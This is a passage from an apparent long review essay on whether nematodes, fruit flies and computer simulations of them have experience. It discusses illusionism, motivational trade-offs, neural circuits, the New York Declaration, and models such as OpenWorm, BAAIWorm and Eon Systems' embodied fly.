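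How clear this answer is depends on how elaborate the self-monitoring has to be. If a creature must believe that it has indescribable inner qualities, worms and flies almost certainly don't qualify. If it only needs an internal state that tracks another, such as a signal that its energy is low, a worm might qualify, and so might some very simple machines. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish allows that the illusion might be partly like perception, with sensory systems directed at the brain's own activity. An animal might have a crude system of that kind without any beliefs about its experience.

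In his 2024 article, Frankish says that experience consists of the reactions themselves, and that monitoring them only adds further reactions. On this view, an animal that cannot introspect can still be in pain. He thinks pain is bad because it takes over attention, disrupts thought and activity, and creates an overwhelming desire for relief.

Frankish tests this account on a case from François Kammerer, another illusionist. A man called Piotr wakes every night in terrible pain, cannot move or speak, and has forgotten everything by morning. His suffering seems very bad although it has almost no outward or lasting effects. Frankish replies that Piotr still has many reactions. His heart races, he can't think about anything else, and he desperately wants the pain to stop. Without these reactions, Frankish argues, Piotr's state would be psychologically identical to feeling no pain, and he can't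 imagine that it would still be excruciating. This is a plausible account of human pain, but a worm can have only a few of Piotr's reactions, and we can't tell from this case how many are enough for pain.

### Video-game characters

If reactions matter and self-monitoring is optional, things much simpler than a worm might have a little experience. Tomasik accepts this in *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, and thinks that computer-controlled game characters differ from animals in degree rather than kind. If human sentience is a boulder, he writes, today's game characters might be a grain of sand. Many of these characters have hit points, a number that falls when they are hurt, and some act to keep it from falling. In Pokémon, for example, a character may spend a turn strengthening its defences against later attacks.

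He also distinguishes between the characters by how we can predict them. A Goomba in Super Mario Bros. walks in one direction until it hits something and then turns round, so we can predict it as we would a bouncing ball. The Hammer Bros. turn to face Mario and eventually chase him, so it becomes useful to say that they know where he is and want to hit him. Dennett called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. *Do artificial reinforcement-learning agents matter morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) makes a similar case for programs that learn from reward and punishment.

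Critics told Tomasik that game characters don't monitor themselves well enough to be conscious. He answers with the psychologist Klaus Scherer's account of emotion, in which monitoring is one of five components. The others evaluate events, regulate the body, prepare actions and express the reaction. Tomasik says that caring only about monitoring is like caring about a manager but not the workers. He suspects that we value monitoring so much because we use it when we introspect. The comparison with a manager and workers is weaker than it looks, because we already know that workers have feelings, while it is disputed whether the other four components involve any feeling without monitoring. Tomasik has no settled view on how much monitoring matters.

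He also extends this reasoning to corporations and to load balancers, which share work among computers, because both pursue goals in much the same sense as the Hammer Bros. He thinks it is partly up to us which of these to care about, and how much. This makes sense if, as Dennett thought, there is no further fact about what a system feels once we know what it does. If Chalmers is right, there is such a fact, and deciding to care about a Goomba would not change whether it feels anything.

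### Whether the question has an answer

Suppose two simulated worms both back away from a touch. In the first, the touch triggers the reversal and changes nothing else. In the second, it also interrupts feeding, makes the worm more sensitive to the next touch and teaches it to avoid the place where it was touched. On Frankish's later view, the second worm has more of what makes pain bad, though far less than a person has. To have the same kind of experience as a living worm, a simulated worm would have to reproduce reactions like these, including the internal ones. Ion channels, synapse counts and the computer's own wiring would matter only through their effects on those reactions.

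Frankish proposes that researchers record how a creature reacts to a standard range of stimuli and use the results to place it in a "consciousness space" with many dimensions. They would then ask where the simulated worm is in the space, instead of whether it is conscious.

The word "experience" may be like the word "warm". Warmth comes in degrees, and there may be no fact about whether a room at 17 degrees counts as warm, even though its temperature is definite. The same could be true of the simulated worm. We might know every one of its reactions and still find that nothing settles whether they amount to experience, in which case more research would not help.

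Many people find it hard to accept that pain could have borderline cases, because it seems that a touch must either hurt the worm or not. Frankish thinks that believers in phenomenal properties are committed to such a sharp line, and like Mogensen he finds it implausible in biology. But Mogensen's case for borderline consciousness does not depend on illusionism, and illusionism does not settle where the borderline cases are. In *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, Dung (2022) argues that illusionism does not directly settle which animals are conscious, though it gives us reason to doubt that consciousness is a single, all-or-nothing property. In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung (2024) adds that people who think consciousness is physical have to accept only limited indeterminacy.

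If experience requires an elaborate model of oneself, there is a definite answer to whether the simulated worm has experience, and it is almost certainly no. If experience requires only aversion, learning and control, a good simulation may have a little, or there may be no fact about whether the simulation has any. The same would be true of the living worm if the simulation reproduced all its reactions.

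## Whether worms and flies have experience in the first place

Chalmers, Seth and Tononi disagree about whether a copy of a worm could share the living worm's experience, but their dispute hardly matters if the living worm has none.

Worms can't tell us whether they feel anything, so researchers look for behaviour that seems to require feeling. A common candidate is the motivational trade-off, in which an animal weighs one need against another, such as getting food against avoiding harm.

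### Why trade-offs looked like evidence

The psychologist Michel Cabanac proposed that animals need a common currency for comparing very different needs, and that pleasure and displeasure provide it. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes an experiment in which Cabanac and a colleague made thirsty rats go through a cold tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The rats drank a little more with each slight increase in the tunnel's temperature or the drink's sweetness. The pattern was so smooth that the experimenters could predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of the two. Cabanac thought that the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and the rats kept going as long as the experience was good on balance.

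*C. elegans* behaves similarly. It will cross a strip of harmful copper or fructose to get to diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually means food. It crosses more readily when the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or it has not eaten for a few hours. Either an animal with 302 neurons has pleasant and unpleasant experiences, or this kind of behaviour is weaker evidence of them than Cabanac thought.

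### The octanol circuit

In *What if worms were sentient?*, Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023) assumed for the sake of argument that trade-offs do show feeling, then looked for the neurons responsible. They chose the worm's response to octanol, a smell that repels it. A feeding worm backs away from dilute octanol quickly but not far, then moves forward again to go on eating. A hungry worm takes longer to stop moving forward, then makes a long reversal and sets off in a new direction to look for food. They interpret the delay as the hungry worm putting up with the smell because there might be food ahead.

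Using earlier experiments, they traced the behaviour to two types of sensory neuron and three types of interneuron (most neurons in the worm come in left and right pairs). ASH detects the octanol. AWC is active all the time, but food smells quieten it. Both connect to the interneuron AIB, which combines their signals. AIB connects to RIM, and both act on AVA, the command neuron for backward movement, which also takes part in the touch response.

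When experimenters killed ASH, worms ignored dilute octanol whether or not they were hungry. When experimenters switched ASH on with light, hungry and fed worms backed away equally, so the effect of hunger must come from outside ASH. Killing AIB made hungry worms stop as promptly as fed ones, but reducing AIB's activity made fed worms as slow as hungry ones, so AIB affects the timing, though not in a simple way.

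Zalucki and colleagues call this circuit necessary and sufficient for the trade-off, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They acknowledge that nobody had tested the response to octanol while silencing or activating RIM or AVA, and that worms without RIM can still make long reversals. Food also acts through NSM, a pair of neurons in the worm's throat. Bacteria stimulate these neurons to release serotonin, which makes ASH more responsive. Without that serotonin, worms surrounded by food behaved as if they were hungry. So NSM is needed for the trade-off too, though it is not one of the five. But the mechanism would still be very simple with a few more types of cell.

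### Similar circuits in mammals

Zalucki and colleagues compared the circuit with parts of the mammalian nervous system that they think do not produce experience. In the spinal cord, fibres from a stretched muscle connect to two successive groups of interneurons and then to motor neurons. Some fibres skip the first group, much as ASH connects directly to several layers in the worm. The retina and the primary visual cortex also have sensory input, layers of interconnected neurons and an output.

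None of the three seems necessary for the experiences connected with it. A person paralysed by a spinal injury can feel the position of a limb when doctors stimulate the cortex. Stimulating the optic nerve produces visual sensations without the retina, and stimulating later visual areas can make people with a damaged primary visual cortex see flashes of light. They argue that none of the three is sufficient either. If circuits like these can process information without producing experience, the worm's circuit probably can too, so a trade-off is not good evidence of feeling.

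The evidence from the paralysed patient shows that the brain can produce a feeling of position without help from the spinal cord, but not that the cord has no experience of its own. Most of us assume it has none, partly because a person with a severed cord reports nothing from below the injury. But neither a spinal cord nor a worm could report its experiences if it had any.

Another problem is that many small circuits in a conscious person's brain would not produce experience by themselves. The octanol circuit is part of a brain of about 180 neurons. If experience depends on how the whole brain works, we learn little about the worm from the fact that five types of neuron are not enough. Zalucki and colleagues reply with an experiment in which monkeys went blind after losing large areas of cortex outside the visual areas, even though the isolated visual areas remained. This is good evidence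 that vision in monkeys needs more than an isolated circuit, but the worm's circuit is not isolated from the rest of the worm.

The resemblance is also rather loose. They point out that the retina has less feedback than the worm's circuit, while in the visual pathway feedback connections outnumber forward ones. Under integrated information theory, that difference would be important, and Chalmers's principle applies only to systems that match in much finer detail. Their argument therefore succeeds against anyone who infers feeling directly from a trade-off. It gives much less reason to think that the worm feels nothing, which they do not claim to have proved.

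### Explained or explained away

Explaining how a hungry worm delays its retreat is an easy problem. Zalucki and colleagues ask whether experience has been "explained or explained away" once we know the neural circuit responsible.

Suppose our only reason to believe that the worm dislikes octanol is that dislike seems the best explanation of its behaviour. If ASH, AIB and serotonin explain that behaviour completely, we lose that reason. But someone could argue that the dislike still exists and that we have found out what it consists of, just as physicists found out what the pressure of a gas consists of when they explained it by the motion of molecules.

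Hunger in mammals suggests that an animal can have feelings even if a mechanism fully explains its behaviour. An empty stomach releases hormones such as ghrelin, which activate a group of neurons in the hypothalamus. In mice, the connection from these neurons to one nearby region is necessary and sufficient to make a food-deprived animal look for food and eat. Zalucki and colleagues expect further details to support the view that this circuitry, rather than the feeling of hunger, explains the behaviour. But if a complete mechanism were a reason to deny that an animal feels anything, it would also be a reason to deny that people feel hungry, which they do.

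The comparison with gases does little to support the case that worms have experience. We can work out a gas's pressure from the motion of its molecules, but nobody can work out a feeling from the activity of the neuron AIB. We know that we feel hunger without having to infer it from a mechanism, so we can look for the processes that accompany the feeling. For the worm, our only evidence was its behaviour. If the same mechanism would produce that behaviour with or without a feeling, the behaviour is no longer evidence either way.

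Frankish holds that pain consists of the reactions themselves, so he would not accept that there is a further feeling to look for. For him, the circuit shows how much of what we call dislike the worm has, which here is a change in when it stops and how far it retreats.

For everyone else, a complete explanation removes a reason to believe in the feeling but is no reason to deny it. Any new evidence has to come from similarities between the worm's mechanism and the mechanisms that accompany experience in people, and we need to know which similarities matter.

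### Which trade-offs count

In *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, Irvine (2020) tested the usual indicators of pain by assuming that the worm *C. elegans* has no experience, so anything it can do must be possible without pain. Of the 14 indicators on a widely used list, she gave an unqualified "yes" to only one, learning to avoid a place where something harmful happened. The worm passed several of the others. Morphine makes it less inclined to avoid dangerous heat, and after experimenters pair a smell with acid, it can remember to avoid the smell for up to 24 hours, a long time for an animal that lives two or three weeks.

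Irvine admits that her assumption may beg the question. Someone who trusts the indicators could take the same results as evidence that worms feel pain. But part of her case does not depend on the assumption. She cites research showing that a rat's spinal cord can learn a simple form of avoidance without the brain. She also points out that an indicator can be good for measuring pain but poor evidence that an animal can feel it. Researchers measure a rat's pain from its grimace, which works well if rats can feel pain, but the grimace is a reflex.

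Irvine still sees a use for behavioural evidence, and suggests looking for abilities that seem to go with consciousness in general, such as remembering places and combining many kinds of information in a decision. Hermit crabs, for example, examine a new shell by sight and touch, compare it with their current one, and remember what they found for up to 40 minutes.

Brown and Birch agree that only some trade-offs are good evidence, but think it would be wrong to abandon a test just because a worm passes it. Their doubts come from how the worm does it. As a rough sketch, the worm goes forward when

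w_d × d > w_b × b

where d is the strength of the diacetyl, b is the strength of the barrier, and the two w's are weights that say how much each signal counts. Hunger lowers w_b or raises w_d. In some cases two sensory neurons and one interneuron are enough to do the sum. Diacetyl is not itself food, and they see no sign that the worm represents the food as something separate from the smell.

They think a trade-off is better evidence if the animal represents things around it, combines information from several senses or from different times, and decides in a way that interacts with attention and memory. By these standards, the trade-offs found in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees provide some evidence, but the worm's trade-offs have none of these features.

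This seems a reasonable way to rank the evidence, but the human data behind it have gaps. Nobody appears to have tested whether people need consciousness to make trade-offs. Pain can even make people worse at tasks such as telling high tones from low ones, and lead them to give too much weight to stopping the pain at once. Brown and Birch hypothesize that a more primitive kind of decision might still depend on being driven by feelings.

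The worm may also be more capable than this suggests. In a 2021 experiment that Zalucki and colleagues describe, worms learned to find food in a T-shaped maze, guided by touch and their sense of their own movement, and kept going the correct way after the food cues were gone. Zalucki and colleagues conclude that worms use sensory maps. They may be right, but a worm could also succeed by learning to turn one way at the junction, without representing the maze. Brown and Birch accept that the worm may be capable of some spatial learning and so may turn out to be sentient.

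### The case for a conscious worm

Becerra, Calixto and Orio (2023) give a more hopeful assessment in *The Conscious Nematode*. They ask whether *C. elegans* has minimal consciousness, meaning any experience at all, and compare the worm with criteria taken from several theories.

| Criterion | Does *C. elegans* meet it? | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct states of the whole nervous system | Yes | About 75% of the neurons active in a waking worm go quiet during sleep |
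| Combining information | Yes | It integrates chemical, mechanical and thermal signals |
| Flexible evaluation | Perhaps | After 15 minutes in salt without food, it switches from approaching salt to avoiding it, for up to five minutes |
| A sense of its own body | Perhaps | Signals about its own movement help it interpret changes in temperature |
| Representing objects | Not known | Any mapping of the world or its body seems limited |
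| Selective attention | Not known | |

They also cite a positive estimate of integrated information, but it came from a model that reduced most of the worm's nervous system to six identical units, so it is weak evidence about the living animal.

Becerra and colleagues argue that the worm's critics rely on tests that are too demanding. One is trace conditioning, in which an animal has to learn that one event predicts another after a gap in time. *C. elegans* failed this test. But the biologists who made it part of a marker of consciousness called unlimited associative learning say that passing shows an animal is conscious, while failing shows nothing either way. Becerra and colleagues make a similar point about navigation. A fruit fly larva searches for food much as the worm does, by crawling forward and turning partly at random. If an adult fly is conscious because it can navigate by memory,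 either the larva is not yet conscious or consciousness does not require such navigation.

They are right that a simple experience might not require memory or a map, but the two criteria the worm clearly meets are both easy problems, and fairly undemanding ones. A heating system that combines readings from several sensors and switches between day and night settings would meet loose versions of both. Low standards keep us from wrongly excluding the worm, but they also make a pass less informative. Becerra and colleagues suggest repeating the conditioning tests with dangerous bacteria, which matter more to a worm than the usual stimuli. Passing such a test would be better evidence than anything now in the table.

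The philosopher Kristin Andrews, in *New paper in Mind & Language*, thinks the worm shows a problem with using lists of criteria to decide which animals are conscious. A team including Birch had drawn up eight criteria for sentience in crabs and lobsters, and by Zalucki and colleagues' count, *C. elegans* meets five of them. Andrews says we can accept that worms are conscious, reject these particular criteria, or stop using such lists, and she chooses the last option. She thinks we need a secure theory of consciousness first, and that we are more likely to get one if we assume all animals are conscious and study how their consciousness differs.

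Assuming that all animals have experience has some appeal as a research policy, because scientists who assume that worms feel nothing are unlikely to design experiments that could show otherwise. But the assumption is not evidence that worms feel anything. It also covers sponges, which have no neurons, so we cannot use it to learn whether anything in the worm's nervous system produces experience. Somebody deciding whether to worry about a simulated worm would still need to know that.

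### The insect brain and the vertebrate midbrain

The case for experience is stronger for flies than for worms, partly because of the structure of their brains. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued that the basis of experience in vertebrates lies in the midbrain, below the cortex, where a system combines information about the animal's needs, body and surroundings. His evidence included children born with little or no cortex, who still have some abilities that normally involve consciousness. Cats and rodents could still orient by sight, defend themselves and play after experimenters removed their cortex.

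In 2016 Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extended this to insects. Birch, in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, sets out their argument as an analogy. The superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain, uses several senses to model the moving animal in its environment, and guides its movements. The central complex of an insect's brain does the same. If the superior colliculus is enough for experience, the central complex should be too.

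Barron and Klein relied on several experiments, one of which Weir describes. Researchers held a fruit fly in place on a ball floating on air. When the fly walked, the ball turned, which moved a virtual scene around the fly. The researchers watched the fly's neurons through a microscope, using proteins that glow when a neuron is active. Activity in the central complex combined information about the fly's movements and orientation, and it changed as the fly turned, like a compass. Barron and Klein thought *C. elegans* had nothing comparable, because it searches for food without representing where the food was before.

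Brian Key, one of the three who described the octanol circuit, rejects the argument's first step. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, he and his colleagues argue that human experience depends on the cortex, and that Merker's evidence came from the movements of animals and children with brain damage. Someone who loses the visual connections beyond the thalamus can go blind in half the visual field even though the route through the midbrain is intact. According to Zalucki and colleagues, monkeys without a superior colliculus could still see, although those also missing part of the frontal cortex had to turn their heads instead of their eyes.

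This is strong evidence that the midbrain alone does not produce normal human vision. It is weaker evidence that the midbrain never produces any experience, since a child who never had a cortex may develop differently from an adult who loses part of one. But the behaviour of such children does not prove that they have experience, because sleepwalkers can unlock doors and make snacks, apparently without awareness.

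If Key is right about humans, Barron and Klein lose their main reason for attributing experience to flies, but it does not follow that flies have none. Irvine notes that several of Key's critics think other brain structures might do in other species what the cortex does in ours. The analogy's other step, that the fly's brain is equivalent to the system Merker describes, is also open to question. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps track of its position and direction, and few people would call it conscious for that reason. Merker's system also ranks the animal's needs, so a compass alone does not make the two equivalent.

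Barron and Klein base their argument on what the central complex does, not what it is made of. If their argument holds for a fly, it applies equally to a simulation that reproduces the same functions, unless experience also depends on living tissue or the computer's physical structure.

### Pain in insects

An experience of moving through space need not be pleasant or unpleasant. To find out whether insects have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders on an uncomfortably hot surface and feeders at room temperature. When the sugar solution was equally strong in both, nearly all the bees chose the cooler feeders. When the hot feeders were moderately sweeter, the bees were divided, and when they were much sweeter, most bees put up with the heat.

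The bees' trade-off differs from the worm's because, as Brown and Birch point out, a bee decided where to land before it felt the heat or tasted the sugar. It must have used what it had learned on earlier visits. *Can insects feel pain?*, a 2022 review by Gibbons and colleagues, reports a follow-up in which the feeders were empty during the test. The bees still chose in the same pattern, but only ten were tested.

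That makes it very hard to maintain that bees are reflex machines. But the bees could still have learned a habit from an unconscious reward signal, which Brown and Birch list as a possible mechanism. They suggest checking whether a bee demands more sugar while standing on the hot surface than when choosing from memory. If so, the heat may be taking over its attention, as pain does in people.

If a smell reaches a fruit fly just after an electric shock has ended, the fly may learn to approach that smell, as if it meant relief. But Irvine reports that this learning may use the same network of cells as ordinary avoidance learning, with different molecular signals, and she doubts that such a difference separates conscious animals from unconscious ones. Male flies also drink alcohol when deprived of mates, even though it shortens their lives. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* takes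 this example from a review by Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*. The same behaviour would occur without any feeling if alcohol and mating acted on one reward system, so it doesn't show that the flies drink to relieve distress.

Chittka and colleagues find support for insect consciousness in several kinds of research, including work on attention like the recordings of fly brain rhythms. They accept that there is "no formal certainty" about it. These findings and the work on the fly's compass show that flies have more of the abilities that accompany experience in people than anyone has shown in worms. How much that raises the probability that flies have experience depends on whether those abilities produce experience or merely occur with it in people.

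### The New York Declaration

On 19 April 2024, a group of biologists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness at New York University. The declaration, reproduced in Silene's *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, says there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in non-human mammals and in birds. For all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, it says only that the evidence indicates "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience. The invertebrates it names are insects, decapod crustaceans such as crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses.

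The two phrases are easy to confuse. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) quotes the declaration's wording correctly, but its headline claims much more. A critic in The Transmitter, who put the number of signatories at 480, called even the actual wording a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. *Phenomenal interface theory* accepts the declaration's use of behavioural markers to judge which animals are conscious, but adds that we would still want to know how and why insects had experience.

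For flies, the declaration's cautious wording seems justified. No agreed theory rules out experience in flies, and they do much more than react to whatever is in front of them. But the declaration does not say how likely experience must be to count as a realistic possibility, so someone who thought flies probably feel nothing could sign it. It does not mention nematodes, but it does not rule them out either, since it lists insects, crustaceans and cephalopods "at minimum".

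## How much of a worm or fly current simulations reproduce

On Chalmers's view, if worms or flies have experience, so does a simulation with the same functional organisation. No existing model has that organisation. Some come much closer than others, but it is hard to tell which from a video of the simulated animal moving.

### OpenWorm

Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986. The first map took 15 years to make, and Zanichelli and colleagues explain that it combined parts of five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male.

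In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University described a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. The group had a map of the worm's neural connections but didn't know their electrical properties. According to the magazine Asterisk, they used machine learning to find values that made the model respond as a real worm would. Because the values were chosen to produce that response, the response is poor evidence that they match those in a real worm.

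OpenWorm, a more ambitious project, began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted that his New Year's resolution was to simulate the worm's whole brain. By early 2011 he and the neuroscience student Stephen Larson had put together a team. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) say in *OpenWorm* that the aim is to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. They built the software in modules so anyone can replace one part when better data arrive.

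One module, c302, simulates the nervous system. Its simplest version uses integrate-and-fire neurons, and its most detailed version divides each cell into compartments and calculates the current through its ion channels. A later overview, also called *OpenWorm*, describes how the team connected c302 to Sibernetic, which simulates the worm's body in a fluid or gel.

OpenWorm copies the wiring from the connectome. But experimenters have recorded the behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers estimate the rest from similar channels in other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the nervous system to the body. The virtual worm can crawl, but its neurons would receive no signal if it bumped into something. To reproduce the touch response, modellers would have to feed current directly into the simulated touch neurons.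 The virtual worm does not yet find food by smell, seek a comfortable temperature or learn.

### A worm that finds food

In 2024 Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a model that sends information from the worm's body back to its nervous system. Virtual food creates a concentration gradient in the fluid around the worm. The worm's sensory neurons respond to the concentration, the network drives the muscles, and the movement changes the concentration the neurons sense next. The worm approaches the food in a zigzag. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, notes that experimenters had observed the same kind of path in living worms.

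The neurons are also more detailed than those in most models. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* explains that the team divided each neuron into segments and simulated both chemical synapses and electrical junctions. The team then adjusted the strengths and delays of the connections until the network reproduced electrical properties observed in worms.

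Much of this detail comes from five neurons. OpenWorm's *DD027*, a design document, says that Zhao and colleagues fitted detailed models to published recordings of these neurons, then gave the same settings to the other neurons in each functional group. Three of the five, AWC, RIM and AVA, belong to the octanol circuit. None of the five is a touch receptor, so if the model includes the touch neuron AVM, its settings presumably come from AWC, which detects smells. The imaging centre says the model covers all 302 neurons, while OpenWorm counts 136.

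When the team altered BAAIWorm's simulated synapses, the worm moved differently. So the network controls the movement, which makes BAAIWorm closer to an emulation than a controller trained to copy a worm's path would be. But approaching food is a small part of what a worm does, and the model's senses are still very simple.

### Why the worm's wiring is not enough

In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working on a separate worm simulation at MIT, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012. Asterisk judged in 2025 that the problem was still open, mainly because researchers know much more about the structure of the worm's nervous system than about how its parts work.

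The connectome doesn't show how strongly a synapse acts, because electron microscopes image only dead tissue. To measure a synapse's strength directly, a researcher has to place an electrode on each cell, which works for about three neurons at once in a worm that has been cut open and cannot move.

Researchers can record from many more cells by giving worms proteins that glow when calcium enters a neuron. In one of the largest studies, Atanas and colleagues filmed about 150 neurons in the head of each of some 60 freely moving worms, taking fewer than two readings a second for 16 minutes per worm. Nobody has yet recorded 90 per cent of a worm's neurons at once.

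Even a complete recording might not be enough. Suppose a neuron's response r depends on two other cells, with activities x₁ and x₂ and connection strengths w₁ and w₂:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If the two cells are always equally active, the recording reveals only the sum of their strengths. Strengths of 2 and 2 fit the data as well as 5 and −1, although the second cell is inhibitory in the latter case. The two models behave identically until someone silences the first cell, and then they make opposite predictions about the effect of the second. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to activate and silence neurons as well as record them.

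Randi and colleagues did this on a large scale, using light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measuring the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not travel as the wiring predicted, because neurons also affect one another through chemicals released outside the synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules of this kind, and researchers have identified 461 pairings between peptides and receptors. The connectome leaves out many such influences, including the dopamine that keeps the touch neurons sensitive.

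The wiring also differs slightly even between genetically identical worms, and it changes when a worm learns. A single map cannot show, for example, how a synapse will change after the worm meets dangerous bacteria.

Simeon and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by training artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. But they receive no sensory input and control no body, and their parts need not correspond to synapses or ion channels. They reproduce the neurons' activity but not the mechanisms that produce it, so in Zanichelli and colleagues' terms they are simulations rather than emulations.

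Even a small nervous system can be hard to copy. Because the worm has only about 300 neurons, many of them have specialised jobs, and modelling one badly can spoil a behaviour. Most are also thought to signal through smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so the standard integrate-and-fire model represents them poorly.

### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

The best-known model of the fly's brain is much larger but much cruder than the worm models. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They took the wiring from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female fly, and used software predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

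Every neuron follows the same two equations:

T dv/dt = g − (v − V_rest)

τ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input that it has recently received. The constants T and τ are 20 and 5 milliseconds, so the voltage changes slowly and the input fades fast. V_rest is −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires when v reaches −45. Each time a neuron fires, g in every neuron downstream changes by

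± 0.275 mV × number of synapses

with a plus sign for excitation and a minus sign for inhibition.

Suppose 20 excitatory synapses connect one neuron to another. A spike in the first adds 5.5 millivolts to g in the second. Because g fades quickly, the second neuron's voltage rises by less than 1 millivolt, but it needs to rise by 7 for the neuron to fire. A single spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so usually several spikes have to arrive close together.

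Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, 0.275, to make the model work, and Mineault says they found it by trial and error. They took the other constants from earlier fly studies. With only one number to adjust, they could not have tuned the model to get each answer right separately, which makes its successes more impressive.

In one test, Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar. Activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, the tube-like mouthpart it feeds with. This happened in every run with the real connectome, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to mild salt, would suppress feeding. When the team activated these neurons in living flies, the flies extended their proboscises less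 often in response to weak sugar.

In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, but in the model it has no effect. Phantom inhibits Scapula, which inhibits another cell that drives the motor neuron MN9, so Phantom may work by stopping Scapula from inhibiting that cell. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Scapula has no activity for Phantom to suppress.

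The model also failed to predict that flies need a cell type called Usnea for feeding. When the researchers reduced the activity of a neuropeptide-processing gene in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Usnea therefore seems to act partly through neuropeptides, which the model omits. The model also leaves out cell shapes, electrical junctions, non-spiking neurons, and internal states such as hunger.

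### Where 91 and 95 per cent come from

When Eon Systems announced its virtual fly in March 2026, its chief executive said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, presented this as a sign of how much information the wiring contains. In a post quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross gave a figure of 95 per cent for the brain model's predictions of motor behaviour.

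Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of their fly brain model's predictions against experiments and found that 91 per cent were right. Most were yes-or-no predictions about particular cells, such as whether activating a cell type would make a fly extend its proboscis. The model had no body at the time, so the figure does not measure how closely Eon's simulated fly behaves like a real one.

The 95 per cent figure comes from an experiment in which Shiu and colleagues activated 106 cell types, one at a time, in living flies and in the model, though their paper doesn't state the figure itself.

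| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 made the flies extend their proboscises, so someone who predicted "no" every time would have been right about 92, or 87 per cent. The model did better because it predicted that 11 cell types would have this effect, and 10 of them did.

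Shiu and colleagues recognised this problem and also reported that the model was 84 per cent accurate when that experiment was excluded. That is still good for such a simple model, but the figure concerns feeding and grooming circuits, which the researchers chose because scientists already understood them well.

### Giving the fly a body

Eon's video shows a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust from its antennae, and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. The company also added an existing model of the fly's visual system. Wissner-Gross's post reported that the brain had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, while the technical account reports about 140,000 neurons.

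The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. If the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, the program activates sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model. Activity spreads along the connectome for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. The program then reads the activity of a few chosen neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body:

- oDN1 sets the forward speed
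- DNa01 and DNa02 steer
- antennal descending neurons start grooming
- MN9 starts feeding

These neurons send simple commands to controllers, which move the legs. Engineers had already trained the controllers to imitate the movements of real flies. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's motion from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The company says it chose the mapping from neural activity to commands by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work together in groups.

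In a real fly, the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, turns the brain's commands into leg movements. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an online critique, says the simulation is missing about 15,000 neurons from this cord. It also points out that a short script that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forward could replace the whole connectome and produce much the same video.

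The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, makes a similar objection in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026). It argues that the trained body can turn almost any signal into a convincing step, so it may hide errors in the brain model. The foundation adds that the virtual world may offer only one sensible action at a time, in which case the brain model would not have to choose between actions.

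These criticisms are right about the video, but the brain model still has some value. Shiu and colleagues had already shown that a model of the real wiring, without a body, can predict which neurons matter for feeding and grooming. When Eon's fly tastes sugar and starts to feed, the signal passes through a simplified copy of a fly's feeding circuit. However, we can learn almost nothing about the connectome from the walking.

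The other gaps are in the simulated brain. Its connection strengths never change, so the fly cannot form long-term memories. It also lacks hormones, and it has no hunger, arousal or mating state to alter its response to the same stimulus. A living fly that has just eaten responds less to sugar than a starving one, but Eon's fly would respond the same way however much it had eaten. Eon also calls the fly's visual activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

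### "Conscious in a limited sense"

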